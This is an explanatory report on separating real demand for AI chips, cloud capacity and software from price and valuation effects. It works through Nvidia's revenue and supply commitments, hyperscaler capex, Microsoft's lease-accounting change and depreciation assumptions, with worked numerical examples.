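# Measuring real demand for AI chips, cloud capacity and software apart from prices and valuations

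## What counts as demand, and how money moves from software users to chip factories

Demand for artificial intelligence (AI) is the quantity of AI software, and of the computing behind it, that buyers want at a given price. Nobody measures that quantity directly. Companies, governments and investors instead publish amounts of money, such as a chipmaker's sales, a cloud company's signed contracts, a software firm's revenue or a start-up's market value. Readers take these amounts as signs of demand, but can easily misread them. Chip sales might reach a quarterly record because buyers bought more chips, because prices rose, or because buyers had just raised a lot of money from investors.

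### The chain of payments

The chain begins with a user, such as a programmer whose employer subscribes to a coding assistant. The firm that sells the assistant often has no AI model of its own, so it sends the programmer's requests to an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that develops leading models. It pays the lab by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. The lab rents most of its computers from cloud companies. The biggest of these are among the hyperscalers, the firms that build data centres on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Hyperscalers buy servers containing AI chips, which are processors built to train or run AI models. Most of those chips come from Nvidia, which designs them, pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, and depends on three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) for memory.

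*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy study, sorts the industry into hardware vendors, cloud providers and labs, but describes these groups as "often overlapping". Google designs chips, runs a cloud and develops the Gemini models, so when someone uses Gemini there may be no outside sale between the software and the chip. The labs are moving in the same direction. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to become large direct buyers of data-centre equipment, on top of what they rent.

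Outsiders get better data towards the hardware end. Nvidia reports its data-centre sales every quarter. The hyperscalers report cloud revenue, capital expenditure (capex, the money they spend on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings) and backlog (contracts signed but not yet delivered). Carpinelli and colleagues point out that these figures don't separate AI from conventional cloud business. Outsiders could see almost nothing of the labs' business until October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing.

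| Layer | What it publishes | How far ahead it orders from the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | If private, an occasional run-rate (recent revenue multiplied up to a year); if listed, usually AI mixed with other products | Hardly at all: it pays as customers use the product |
| AI lab | Anthropic, quarterly accounts; OpenAI, run-rates and leaked accounts; Google and Meta, no separate figures | Within the quarter for short-term capacity, otherwise years |
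| Cloud company | Quarterly revenue, capex and backlog | Roughly one to two years |
| Chipmaker | Quarterly data-centre revenue and promises to suppliers | About a year for memory |
| Chip factories and memory makers | Quarterly revenue and margins | About two years to add capacity |

Usage fees pass from user to lab to cloud within weeks, but capacity has to be ordered long in advance, and a lab that waits pays more. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing under short-term deals in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments come to about $895 billion. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile drawn largely from the prospectus, $69.8 billion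 of that falls due within a year, about half of the total before 2031, and nearly all the rest by 2045.

22V Research (2026) noted that the chip designer Broadcom was already discussing Anthropic's needs for 2027 and 2028 in September 2026. The analyst Azeem Azhar says in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that memory makers have sold their output a year in advance. The investor Gil, in *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, expects memory to hold back construction for about two years while the memory makers build factories. A chip order placed in 2026 is therefore based on someone's forecast for 2027 or 2028 and has little to do with how many tokens people used in 2026.

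### Final demand and the $100 subscription

Final demand is spending by people and organisations that use AI, not spending by firms that build computing capacity or resell it. National statisticians classify spending differently. In Carpinelli and colleagues' scheme, a consumer's ChatGPT subscription is final consumption, but the same subscription bought by a car manufacturer is an intermediate input and doesn't appear directly in GDP. When OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud, that can count as investment in research, and therefore as final. For judging demand, it is more useful to treat the car manufacturer as a user and OpenAI as a supplier preparing something to sell.

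The distinction matters because it prevents double counting. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, summarising a report by Azhar's research group Exponential View, gives an example. A customer pays $100 to Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. Cursor pays about $60 of that to an AI lab, and the lab pays about $30 to a cloud company. The three firms' combined revenue is about $190, though the customer spent $100.

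In an example with invented round numbers, the cloud company spends $15 a year replacing worn-out servers, and the chipmaker pays $5 of that to factories and memory makers.

| Layer | Revenue | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI lab | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Chipmaker | $15 | $5 | $10 |
| Factories and memory makers | $5 | – | $5 |
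| Total | $210 | | $100 |

Only the last column adds up to what the customer paid. Published totals contain the same error on a much larger scale. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, found figures for 2025 ranging from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, depending mostly on which layers the compiler included. The low figure follows the scope used by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025), whose estimate leaves out chips, the hosting of models and AI features inside existing software. Removing the overlaps also takes guesswork. Dubach subtracts $7 billion for Anthropic models that Amazon and Google resell, and labels that number an assumption.

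Exponential View's own estimate, after removing the overlaps, is $110 billion for the year to June 2026, excluding China. This is probably the most careful figure available, but it isn't quite final demand because, as Azhar explained, it includes what the labs pay cloud companies for training capacity, and a lab can pay for training with investors' money. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as given in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers, which can't happen in the table above.

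### Why investment runs ahead of revenue

The table also assumes that nothing grows. Suppose that $30 of yearly cloud revenue requires $90 of servers, which last six years. If use is steady, the cloud company replaces a sixth of them each year, which gives the $15. Now suppose it expects users to spend $300 next year instead of $100. It will need $270 of servers, so this year it must buy another $180 on top of the $15 for replacement. The chipmaker then sells $195 of equipment in a year when users have paid $100 for software.

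If the forecast is right, users spend $300 the next year. If they then keep spending $300, the cloud company needs only replacements, a sixth of $270, and its order drops to $45. Chip sales fall by 77 per cent in the year that final demand triples, even though nobody in the example has made a mistake or hidden anything. Equipment sales mostly follow the expected growth of use, so they can fall when growth stops even if use stays high.

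DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, puts spending on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026 at $30 billion, of which $22.5 billion ended up with data-centre operators, and compares it with Nvidia's revenue of $81.6 billion. Nvidia's total includes sales to gamers and others; its data-centre revenue was $75.2 billion, according to Wang and Chen (2026) in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. That is still two and a half times the $30 billion spent on generative AI software and computing services.

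A year's capex and a year's revenue are in any case the wrong pair to compare, because the servers go on earning. Accountants spread their cost over their working life as depreciation. Wang and Chen write the condition for the investment to pay as

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ L + running costs + r × K

where L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K the capital invested and r the yearly return that the providers of capital require. For the $90 of servers, with $6 of running costs and a required return of 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 15 + 6 + 9 = $30, exactly the cloud revenue. Shorten the servers' life to four years and it becomes $37.50, and the cloud company loses money on the same customers. (With several years' purchases on the books, the depreciation term has to cover all of them, not only the latest.)

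Estimates of how fast AI equipment pays for itself differ enormously. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips pays back in about a year, since it costs about $4.5 million to install and rents at quoted prices for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Newton (2026), in *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of the industry, divides $55 billion of yearly computing purchases by $2.1 trillion of investment and gets a yield of 2.6 per cent. The rack estimate assumes full use at list prices, while Newton's investment figure includes a great deal of capacity that isn't running yet. Suppliers don't have to wait for the equipment to pay for itself because, as Newton observes, they book the whole sale at once, while the hyperscaler carries the cost for five years or more.

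### How much, at what price, with whose money

Three questions take any of these figures apart: how much are customers buying, at what price, and with whose money?

Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows why all of them are necessary. Revenue rose 47 per cent on the previous quarter, to $17 billion. The company estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, so at the old prices it would have risen about 52 per cent. The quantity sold therefore grew faster than revenue. Anthropic's spending on computing, by contrast, probably grew faster than the amount of computing it bought. Sacra's figures imply that the bill rose by nearly 80 per cent, to $9.9 billion, but much of the new capacity was the expensive short-term kind. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the first nine months, so customers were covering its running costs,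 unlike OpenAI's customers in 2025.

Complaints that AI figures are "inflated" conflate three problems that need different corrections. One is product prices. If a server costs more because memory has become scarce, the buyer's capex and the supplier's revenue both rise without any extra computing. The correction is to divide the dollar figures by a price index, or to count chips or gigawatts instead.

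Asset repricing involves no purchase of computing. Anthropic's operating loss in that same quarter was $567 million, but its net loss was $23.3 billion. Nearly all of the difference came from convertible notes, which are debts that the holder can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. As investors valued the company's shares more highly, the amount it owed the holders rose, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as an expense. Someone who owns a stake in a lab may instead record a profit without any sale. Measures of demand should exclude these gains and losses.

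Purchases financed by high valuations are harder to adjust for. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, selling about 6.7 per cent of itself. At the $380 billion valuation of its February round, the same stake would have raised about $26 billion. The extra $39 billion can pay for real computing on real chips. Neither a price index nor a cleaned-up income statement will show this effect, because goods and cash both change hands, so one has to trace where the cash came from.

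### Why a real purchase may not last

Wang and Chen stress that a technology can be useful and its suppliers still be overpriced, and sales call for the same caution. They note that during a shortage, customers may order twice, hoping to be served once; the chipmaker's revenue is genuine until supply catches up and the second order disappears. Some software spending may also be exploratory. DeLong asks whether users pay because the tools help them now or because they want to be ready for later versions, and thinks nobody knows. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described companies balking at the cost and cited a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 firms in which "the value didn't arrive" after the investment.

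Anthropic's customers show little sign of leaving. Its net revenue retention is about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. But they have committed to very little future spending, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, drew attention to the mismatch between Anthropic's fixed commitments and its customers' freedom to leave. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, against the $895 billion it has committed to spend.

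Suppliers can be exposed in the same way. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the whole output of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, under a contract that runs to May 2029. SpaceX disclosed the deal in its listing documents. Azhar estimates that SpaceX has invested about $26 billion to support this contract and another with Google, and that Anthropic's payments alone would recover that sum in 21 months. But Newton reports that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

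## Reading chip orders, shipments and supply commitments

An AI chip appears in several companies' accounts before anyone switches it on. The chipmaker commits to buying the memory and factory time needed to make it, a customer orders it, a server maker takes delivery, and the chipmaker records a sale. The first and last steps can be two years apart, yet journalists describe all of them as demand.

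### Orders, revenue and promises to suppliers

An order is a customer's request for chips by some date. Some contracts let the customer postpone or cancel. A shipment is a physical delivery. The seller records revenue when the buyer takes control of the goods, usually at or near delivery. The buyer is often a server maker, which builds the chips into machines for a hyperscaler.

A supply commitment is a chipmaker's promise to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers. The chipmaker can make this promise before any customer has ordered anything.

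| Figure | What has happened | Does Nvidia publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supply commitment | Nvidia has promised to buy parts or factory capacity | Yes, every quarter |
| Order | A customer has asked for chips | No regular total |
| Shipment | Chips have left for the buyer | No count |
| Recognised revenue | The buyer has control of the chips and has paid or owes the money | Yes, every quarter |

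When demand is growing, supply commitments usually rise first, because the chipmaker has to reserve memory and packaging long before it has chips to sell. In a downturn, orders fall first as customers cancel or stop ordering, but revenue can keep rising while the chipmaker fills its backlog. Supply commitments barely change, because suppliers hold the chipmaker to them.

Orders would therefore give the best early warning, but outsiders learn about them only from occasional remarks. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported that Nvidia's executives had "visibility" into $500 billion of spending on its most advanced chips over 14 months. "Visibility" has no accounting definition and can combine signed orders with customers' plans and the company's own guesses. In August 2026, according to CIO Dive, Nvidia and Amazon announced that Amazon's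 cloud would deploy another 2 million Nvidia chips, but such an announcement may not rest on firm orders.

Expected orders sometimes fail to arrive. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said of China that "sizable purchase orders never materialized in the quarter", and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition.

### Nvidia's quarter to 25 October 2026

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third quarter, up 20 per cent from the previous quarter and 103 per cent from a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia gave no shipment count or average selling price for Vera Rubin, the new system it began shipping during the quarter. An outsider can't divide the revenue into quantity and price without other data.

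Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre total and other buyers for $47.5 billion. Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the November earnings call, puts quarter-on-quarter growth at 23 per cent for the hyperscalers and 18 per cent for the rest. Three months earlier the other buyers were growing faster, at 25 per cent against 13 per cent for the hyperscalers (Tunguz, 2026). Kress stressed then that about half of the data-centre business came from beyond the hyperscalers, and Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, called the results the toughest rebuttal yet to people who see an AI bubble.

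I̶t is doubtful that the split can bear so much weight.

The "other" group includes neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They rent many of these chips to hyperscalers and AI labs. According to Eastmoney's translation, Kress attributed the group's growth mainly to deliveries to the leading neoclouds and to labs starting to build their own data centres. The number of direct buyers can therefore grow while the chips still go to the same few users.

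### The extra week

Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, plus or minus 3 per cent, according to the outlook reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). That is 12 per cent more than in the quarter just reported, but the next quarter "includes an additional week", so part of the increase would come from the extra week.

Nvidia's financial year ends on the last Sunday in January. The year covered by its *Form 10-K* (2026) ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, which is 52 weeks. The current year ends on 31 January 2027, so it has 53 weeks. The first three quarters took up 39 of them, which leaves 14 for the fourth quarter.

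| | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Quarter to 31 January 2027 (forecast) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $130.0 billion | 12.2% |
| Weeks | 13 | 14 | |
| Revenue per week | $8.91 billion | $9.29 billion | 4.2% |

Nvidia's range implies growth in average weekly sales of about 1 to 7 per cent. The extra week also inflates growth on the previous year. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) gives the forecast as growth of about 90 per cent on the year, but average weekly sales would grow by about 76 per cent. The following quarter will have 13 weeks, compared with 14 in the quarter before, so steady weekly sales would appear as a 7 per cent fall.

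The 4 per cent isn't a good prediction of Nvidia's sales growth, however, because companies tend to forecast cautiously. In August Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the October quarter, plus or minus 2 per cent, and then beat the midpoint by 7 per cent. If it beat its new forecast by the same percentage, revenue would reach about $139 billion, and revenue per week would grow by close to 12 per cent rather than 4.

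A 4 per cent rise in weekly revenue also doesn't mean 4 per cent more hardware. Nvidia expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold) to drop from about 75 per cent to between 71 and 72. At the middle of that range, its weekly cost of goods would rise by about 18 per cent. Nvidia may be delivering a lot more hardware per dollar of revenue, or paying a lot more for the same parts, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

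### $390 billion of promises to suppliers

GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments for the July quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the total at $390 billion by October. Commitments therefore rose 40 per cent in a quarter when revenue rose 20 per cent.

If Nvidia meets its forecast for the January quarter, its revenue for the year will be about $424 billion. It expects revenue to grow 75 per cent the following year, to about $741 billion, at a gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent. The goods sold that year would cost roughly $204 billion, so the $390 billion would pay for nearly two years of purchases at that rate.

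So Nvidia is planning for sales to stay very high after January 2028. That plan deserves some weight, since Nvidia talks to every large buyer and has its own money at stake. Its supply commitments also rose by 63 per cent in the quarter to October 2025, and its quarterly revenue doubled over the next year. But if customers change their minds, Nvidia still has to take the parts, renegotiate or pay. Cisco had the same problem in 2001, when orders for its networking equipment collapsed.

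The total can also grow for reasons that have little to do with expected sales, such as higher part prices and longer contracts. Memory had become scarce and expensive, and the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* implies that it made up more than half of the August total. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade. If a company buys $100 billion of parts a year, moving from two-year to four-year contracts raises its commitments from $200 billion to $400 billion without increasing its annual purchases.

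Nvidia may also reserve capacity to keep it from rivals, and capacity reserved for that reason is weak evidence of customer demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* describes the commitments as a way of denying competitors capacity at TSMC and elsewhere. It also says that Jensen Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable before he resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026.

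Headline commitment totals differ in what they include. The $390 billion figure covers only supply, while Shilov's larger figure of $540 billion also includes promises to customers. Tunguz's $581 billion for the previous quarter included power guarantees, leases and $101 billion of shares in other companies.

### What a shortage does to sales and orders

When a product is scarce, its sales mostly measure how much suppliers can make. According to Eastmoney's account of the November call, Nvidia charges all customers on the same terms and gives priority to those with sites ready and funding in place. Kress also linked the higher forecast for next year partly to extra support from suppliers.

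Suppose customers want 150 chips a month at the going price and Nvidia can make 100. It sells 100, so sales understate demand by a third. Now suppose demand falls to 120 while output rises to 110. Sales rise 10 per cent even though demand has fallen by a fifth. A shortage therefore hides both the level of demand and changes in it, including the declines investors most want to know about.

Sales figures also leave out demand from buyers who aren't allowed to buy. Nvidia's forecast assumes no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, however much Chinese companies would order if they could. Nvidia's gaming customers have also had to wait, and the company's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* warned that supply constraints would hold back gaming sales from early 2026.

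Orders, by contrast, can overstate demand during a shortage. Suppose ten buyers each need 100 chips from a supplier that can make only 500, so each receives 50. Next time, each orders 200 in the hope of receiving 100. Total orders double from 1,000 to 2,000, although nobody needs more chips. The supplier then expands and delivers 1,000. Each buyer now has the 100 chips it wanted and cancels the rest of its order, which removes 1,000 chips from the supplier's orders with no change in chip use.

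Wang and Chen's warning about double orders applies to this sort of case. Nvidia's rationing rule gives some protection, since a buyer with no powered building and no money can't easily join the queue twice. The rule works less well further down the supply chain. An AI lab looking for capacity may negotiate with three cloud companies, and each may order chips in the hope of winning the contract. Because all three companies have sites and funding, the rule may not screen out these duplicate orders for one lab's demand.

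During the shortage, few of the surplus orders turn into revenue because the supplier can't fill them. The danger comes when supply catches up, because customers then cancel some duplicate orders and leave the chips from others in warehouses.

Delivery times help show which stage the market has reached. The waiting time is roughly the number of chips on order divided by the number shipped each week. With 520 on order and 10 shipped a week, a new customer waits a year. If the wait drops to six months because weekly shipments have doubled, the supplier has caught up with its orders. If shipments are still 10 a week, the number of chips on order has halved.

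A chipmaker's inventory can rise ahead of strong sales, because preparing a new product takes a lot of parts. Nvidia's inventory rose 32 per cent in the quarter to October 2025, faster than its sales, and a strong year followed. A build-up of finished chips, or of unused servers at its customers, would be more worrying. The evidence on unused servers from late 2026 is reassuring. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous system took, though these were the first deliveries and probably went to the best-prepared sites.

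Inventory held by distributors can also distort sales figures. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 13 per cent in the quarter to January 2026 as distributors' inventories shrank after the holidays. Nvidia had recorded the earlier sales when it supplied the distributors, whether or not gamers had yet bought the cards.

Slower payment is another warning sign. Tunguz found that Nvidia's average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, and that customers owed it $63 billion at the end of the quarter. He attributes the change to easier payment terms for buyers outside the hyperscalers. Those chips were delivered, but some buyers may have needed help to pay for them.

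### Checking Nvidia against its suppliers

Suppliers' figures often come out sooner than Nvidia's, and they cover its competitors too.

| Indicator | How often | What it adds | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's sales | Monthly | Covers Nvidia and most custom chips | Remove phones and other products; allow for the exchange rate |
| Advanced packaging capacity | Irregular estimates | Sets a ceiling on the number of finished chips | Larger chips take up more capacity each |
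| High-bandwidth memory | Quarterly company reports | Shows another limit on output | Separate price from quantity |
| Korean exports | Monthly, with early figures for part of the month | An early sign of memory sales | Compare value with weight |
| Taiwanese exports | Monthly | Covers servers as well as chips | Allow for assembly moving to other countries |

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. If its AI sales kept rising while Nvidia's stalled, buyers would probably be switching to other designs rather than cutting back. TSMC's monthly sales total also includes phone and laptop processors and varies with delivery dates, so comparing three months with the same three a year earlier is safer. Because TSMC reports in New Taiwan dollars, a 5 per cent rise in that currency against the US dollar would make unchanged US dollar sales look almost 5 per cent lower.

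The comparison also has to allow for a lag. A chip spends months in manufacturing, packaging and server assembly, so Nvidia's October quarter reflects TSMC's sales in early summer more than TSMC's sales in October.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. AI chips cannot be finished without this step, so packaging capacity gives a useful upper limit on how many Nvidia and its rivals can ship. However, TSMC no longer accounts for all of this capacity. The release that TechPowerUp reprinted lists the packaging companies Amkor and Siliconware among the partners with which Nvidia plans to expand production.

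The main difficulty with memory is price. If Korea's memory exports rise 80 per cent in value but only 10 per cent in weight, their value per kilogram has risen 64 per cent. Most of the increase in export value then comes from higher prices or a shift towards more valuable kinds of memory, rather than from growth in quantity.

Exports from different countries can't simply be added together. Korean memory goes to Taiwan, where factories package it with a processor, and then leaves Taiwan inside a server. Its value appears in both countries' exports, so adding them counts it twice, as with the $100 subscription.

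### Custom chips and Nvidia's share of capex

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, neither Nvidia nor Google records a chip sale. The spending shows up in Google's capex and in the revenue of Broadcom and TSMC.

Comparing revenues understates how much computing these chips provide. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, an Nvidia chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. Suppose a custom chip does the same work and also costs $25 to make, but sells for $50 because its designer accepts a lower margin. If a hyperscaler switches, Nvidia loses $100 of sales and the designer gains $50. The factories and memory makers receive the same $25 either way, so their figures are a better guide to the total quantity.

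*Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) compares Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers with what the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment. In the June quarter of 2026, the operators spent $181.5 billion. Nvidia's sales were $48.7 billion, or 26.8 cents for each dollar of that spending, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Over that period, the operators' other spending rose about 36 per cent relative to their spending with Nvidia.

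Custom chips are the obvious explanation for the fall in Nvidia's share. If they cost half as much as Nvidia's chips, as in the example, they would have had to replace more than a fifth of the hyperscalers' Nvidia purchases within nine months to account for all of it. Higher memory prices could also have reduced Nvidia's share, since hyperscalers buy memory for their ordinary servers too. If that memory made up a tenth of capex at the start, its price would have had to more than triple to cause the whole fall.

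A third possibility is timing. Hyperscalers must put up buildings and connect power before they can use chips, and Nvidia gives priority to sites that are ready. During a building boom, Nvidia's share of hyperscaler capex would fall, then recover as the chips arrive. The 23 per cent jump in Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers in the October quarter fits this account, though the launch of Vera Rubin would have raised sales anyway.

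The comparison also depends on the starting point. Chen's title says that the capex dollar buys less Nvidia than it did a year ago, but the growth rates don't support that. The five companies' spending rose 87 per cent over the year, while Nvidia's hyperscaler revenue rose 102 per cent (S&P Global, 2026). These rates imply that Nvidia's share a year earlier was about 24.8 cents of each capex dollar. It rose to 33.2 cents in a single quarter, then fell most of the way back.

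Nvidia's share rose slightly over the full year, although its fall since the peak suggests that Nvidia is losing ground to custom chips. Custom chips have probably taken some of the growth, but an unusually high starting point and the timing of construction seem likely to explain much of the fall. The October quarter allows another test. At 26.8 cents per dollar of capex, Nvidia's $60.1 billion would correspond to about $224 billion of capex by the five companies. If they spent less than that in the September quarter, Nvidia's share went up.

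## Reading capital expenditure and checking it against national accounts

Hyperscalers' capex is probably the most quoted sign of AI demand, and whether Nvidia's share of their spending recovered in the autumn also depends on it. But the companies don't all count the same things as capex. In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for the year by $15 billion without changing its investment plans.

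### What goes into capex

Capex for a data centre covers land, buildings, power and cooling equipment, and servers. Carpinelli and colleagues estimated the 2025 cost of installing one rack of 72 Nvidia chips.

| Item | Cost per rack | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including the chips | $3.00 million | 67% |
| Electrical systems | $0.53 million | 12% |
| Cooling | $0.38 million | 8% |
| Building | $0.24 million | 5% |
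| Land | $0.12 million | 3% |
| Other | $0.24 million | 5% |
| Total | $4.50 million | 100% |

A company's total capex can cover a lot besides AI. Amazon's $220 billion plan for 2026 includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 570,000 a quarter. The rack estimate works out to $62,500 per chip, including building and power, so those chips would cost about $35 billion, less than half of Amazon's capex for the quarter. The rest presumably went on warehouses, ordinary servers, more expensive hardware and sites that will receive their chips later.

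Companies also rent data centres, often for many years. Accountants classify leases that resemble purchases as finance leases and the rest, which resemble ordinary rent, as operating leases. Microsoft counts finance leases in capex but not operating leases. On its October 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said it records the full principal of a finance lease when the lease begins. A 15-year lease with a principal of $1 billion therefore adds $1 billion to capex in one quarter if it is a finance lease and nothing if it is an operating lease, even if the building and servers are the same.

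A cloud company's capex also excludes equipment that its customers supply. According to its prospectus, which Klein quotes, Anthropic buys some computing equipment directly and has other firms run it in leased data centres. Those servers belong in Anthropic's capex, and the landlord's capex covers only the building.

### July to September 2026

The simplest common definition of capital expenditure is the cash a company paid for property and equipment during the quarter. Every company reports this figure, but it leaves out newly leased capacity.

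| Company | Cash paid, July–September 2026 | Capex plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | about $170 billion, with finance leases |
| Meta, Oracle and SpaceX together | about $83 billion | Meta: up to $145 billion |
| Total | about $250 billion | |

The Amazon figure comes from 中财网's *北美云厂商资本开支暴增 AI基建链迎来强催化* (2026), a Chinese market report, and is probably net of equipment sales and incentives, since Amazon usually deducts both. Alphabet's comes from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Klein puts the six companies' combined spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion, three times the rate at the start of 2025. The fourth row is the remainder after subtracting the first three. Oracle's quarters end in August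 and November, so it has no July–September figure. Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026) gives Meta's plan, which averages at most $36 billion a quarter.

中财网 also gives a total of more than $247 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta alone. That would leave about $75 billion for Meta, more than half of its maximum for the whole year. The total may also include Oracle and SpaceX, because it is so close to Klein's.

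Nvidia's share of capex rose only if the five largest cloud operators spent less than $224 billion. For that to be true, SpaceX must have accounted for more than $26 billion of Klein's total, but Azhar estimates that SpaceX has invested only about $26 billion altogether behind its contracts with Anthropic and Google. Nvidia's share therefore probably stayed level or fell a little further, even with Vera Rubin on sale. This is weak evidence that construction timing alone doesn't explain the earlier fall, because Klein's total is rounded and Nvidia's quarter ended almost four weeks after the hyperscalers' did.

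### How Microsoft's forecast fell by $20 billion

Microsoft had forecast capex of $190 billion for calendar 2026. In July it said it would assume that its data centres and offices last 25 years, up from 15. Finance chief Amy Hood said on the earnings call that more of its future data-centre leases would become operating leases as a result, which lowered the forecast to about $175 billion. She said investment expectations for the year were otherwise unchanged.

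Under US accounting rules, a building's life helps determine whether a lease on it counts as a finance lease. One test is whether the lease runs for the major part of the building's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean 75 per cent. If a new building lasts 15 years, any lease longer than about 11 years passes that test. If it lasts 25 years, the lease has to run for almost 19, so a 15-year lease drops out of capex unless it meets another test, such as having payments that add up to nearly the full value of the building.

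In October, Microsoft lowered the forecast again, to about $170 billion, this time because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity. Microsoft now expects that capacity in the first half of 2027. Capex for July to September was $45.2 billion, though Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion, as Bishop noted in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026).

| Date | Forecast for 2026 | Change | Cause |
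|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | $190 billion | | |
| July | about $175 billion | –$15 billion | Longer building lives moved leases out of capex |
| October | about $170 billion | –$5 billion | Late deliveries moved into 2027 |

Someone who saw only the first and last forecasts would conclude that Microsoft had cut its investment by a tenth. Headlines gave the same impression. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026), for example, ran above a caption explaining that spending plans hadn't changed. Dan Romanoff, a Morningstar analyst quoted by CFO Dive, did not find the accounting change controversial. That seems fair, as 25 years isn't an unusual lifespan for a building and Microsoft explained the effect openly.

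The change distorts comparisons over time. Microsoft's capex was $72.9 billion in the first half of 2026, under the old assumption. Its forecast implies about $97 billion in the second half, an increase of 33 per cent. With the $15 billion of leases added back, the increase is about 54 per cent.

Cash payments for property and equipment aren't affected, since they never included new leases. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus those payments, may look slightly worse over time. Rent on an operating lease reduces cash from operations, whereas principal repayments on a finance lease count as financing, so they don't reduce free cash flow.

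Microsoft has also signed $329.1 billion of data-centre leases that haven't started, according to The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*. They begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and run for one to 20 years, so under the new assumption a large part of them may never appear in capex.

### How long the assets last

The life that a company assumes for an asset also determines how much depreciation it charges against profit each year. The building in the rack example costs $240,000, so the annual charge is $16,000 over 15 years and $9,600 over 25, a difference of $6,400. The servers cost $3 million, and assuming they last five years instead of six raises the annual charge by $100,000, from $500,000 to $600,000. This is why Microsoft could expect only a minimal benefit to its operating income from adding ten years to the life of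 its buildings, and why investors argue instead about how long chips last.

Microsoft spent some $34 billion, about three-quarters of its capex in July to September, on short-lived assets, mainly processors. A year of purchases at that rate would come to $136 billion. Depreciation on them would be about $23 billion a year over six years, or $34 billion a year over four. The difference equals about 7 per cent of Microsoft's operating income in fiscal 2026.

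If the company's purchases stay at $136 billion a year, the gap widens until the fourth year, when the four-year assumption produces $45 billion more depreciation than the six-year one. The gap then closes, and by the sixth year both assumptions produce a charge of $136 billion. Assuming too long a life therefore overstates profits most during a build-up, when investors are deciding whether the spending is worthwhile.

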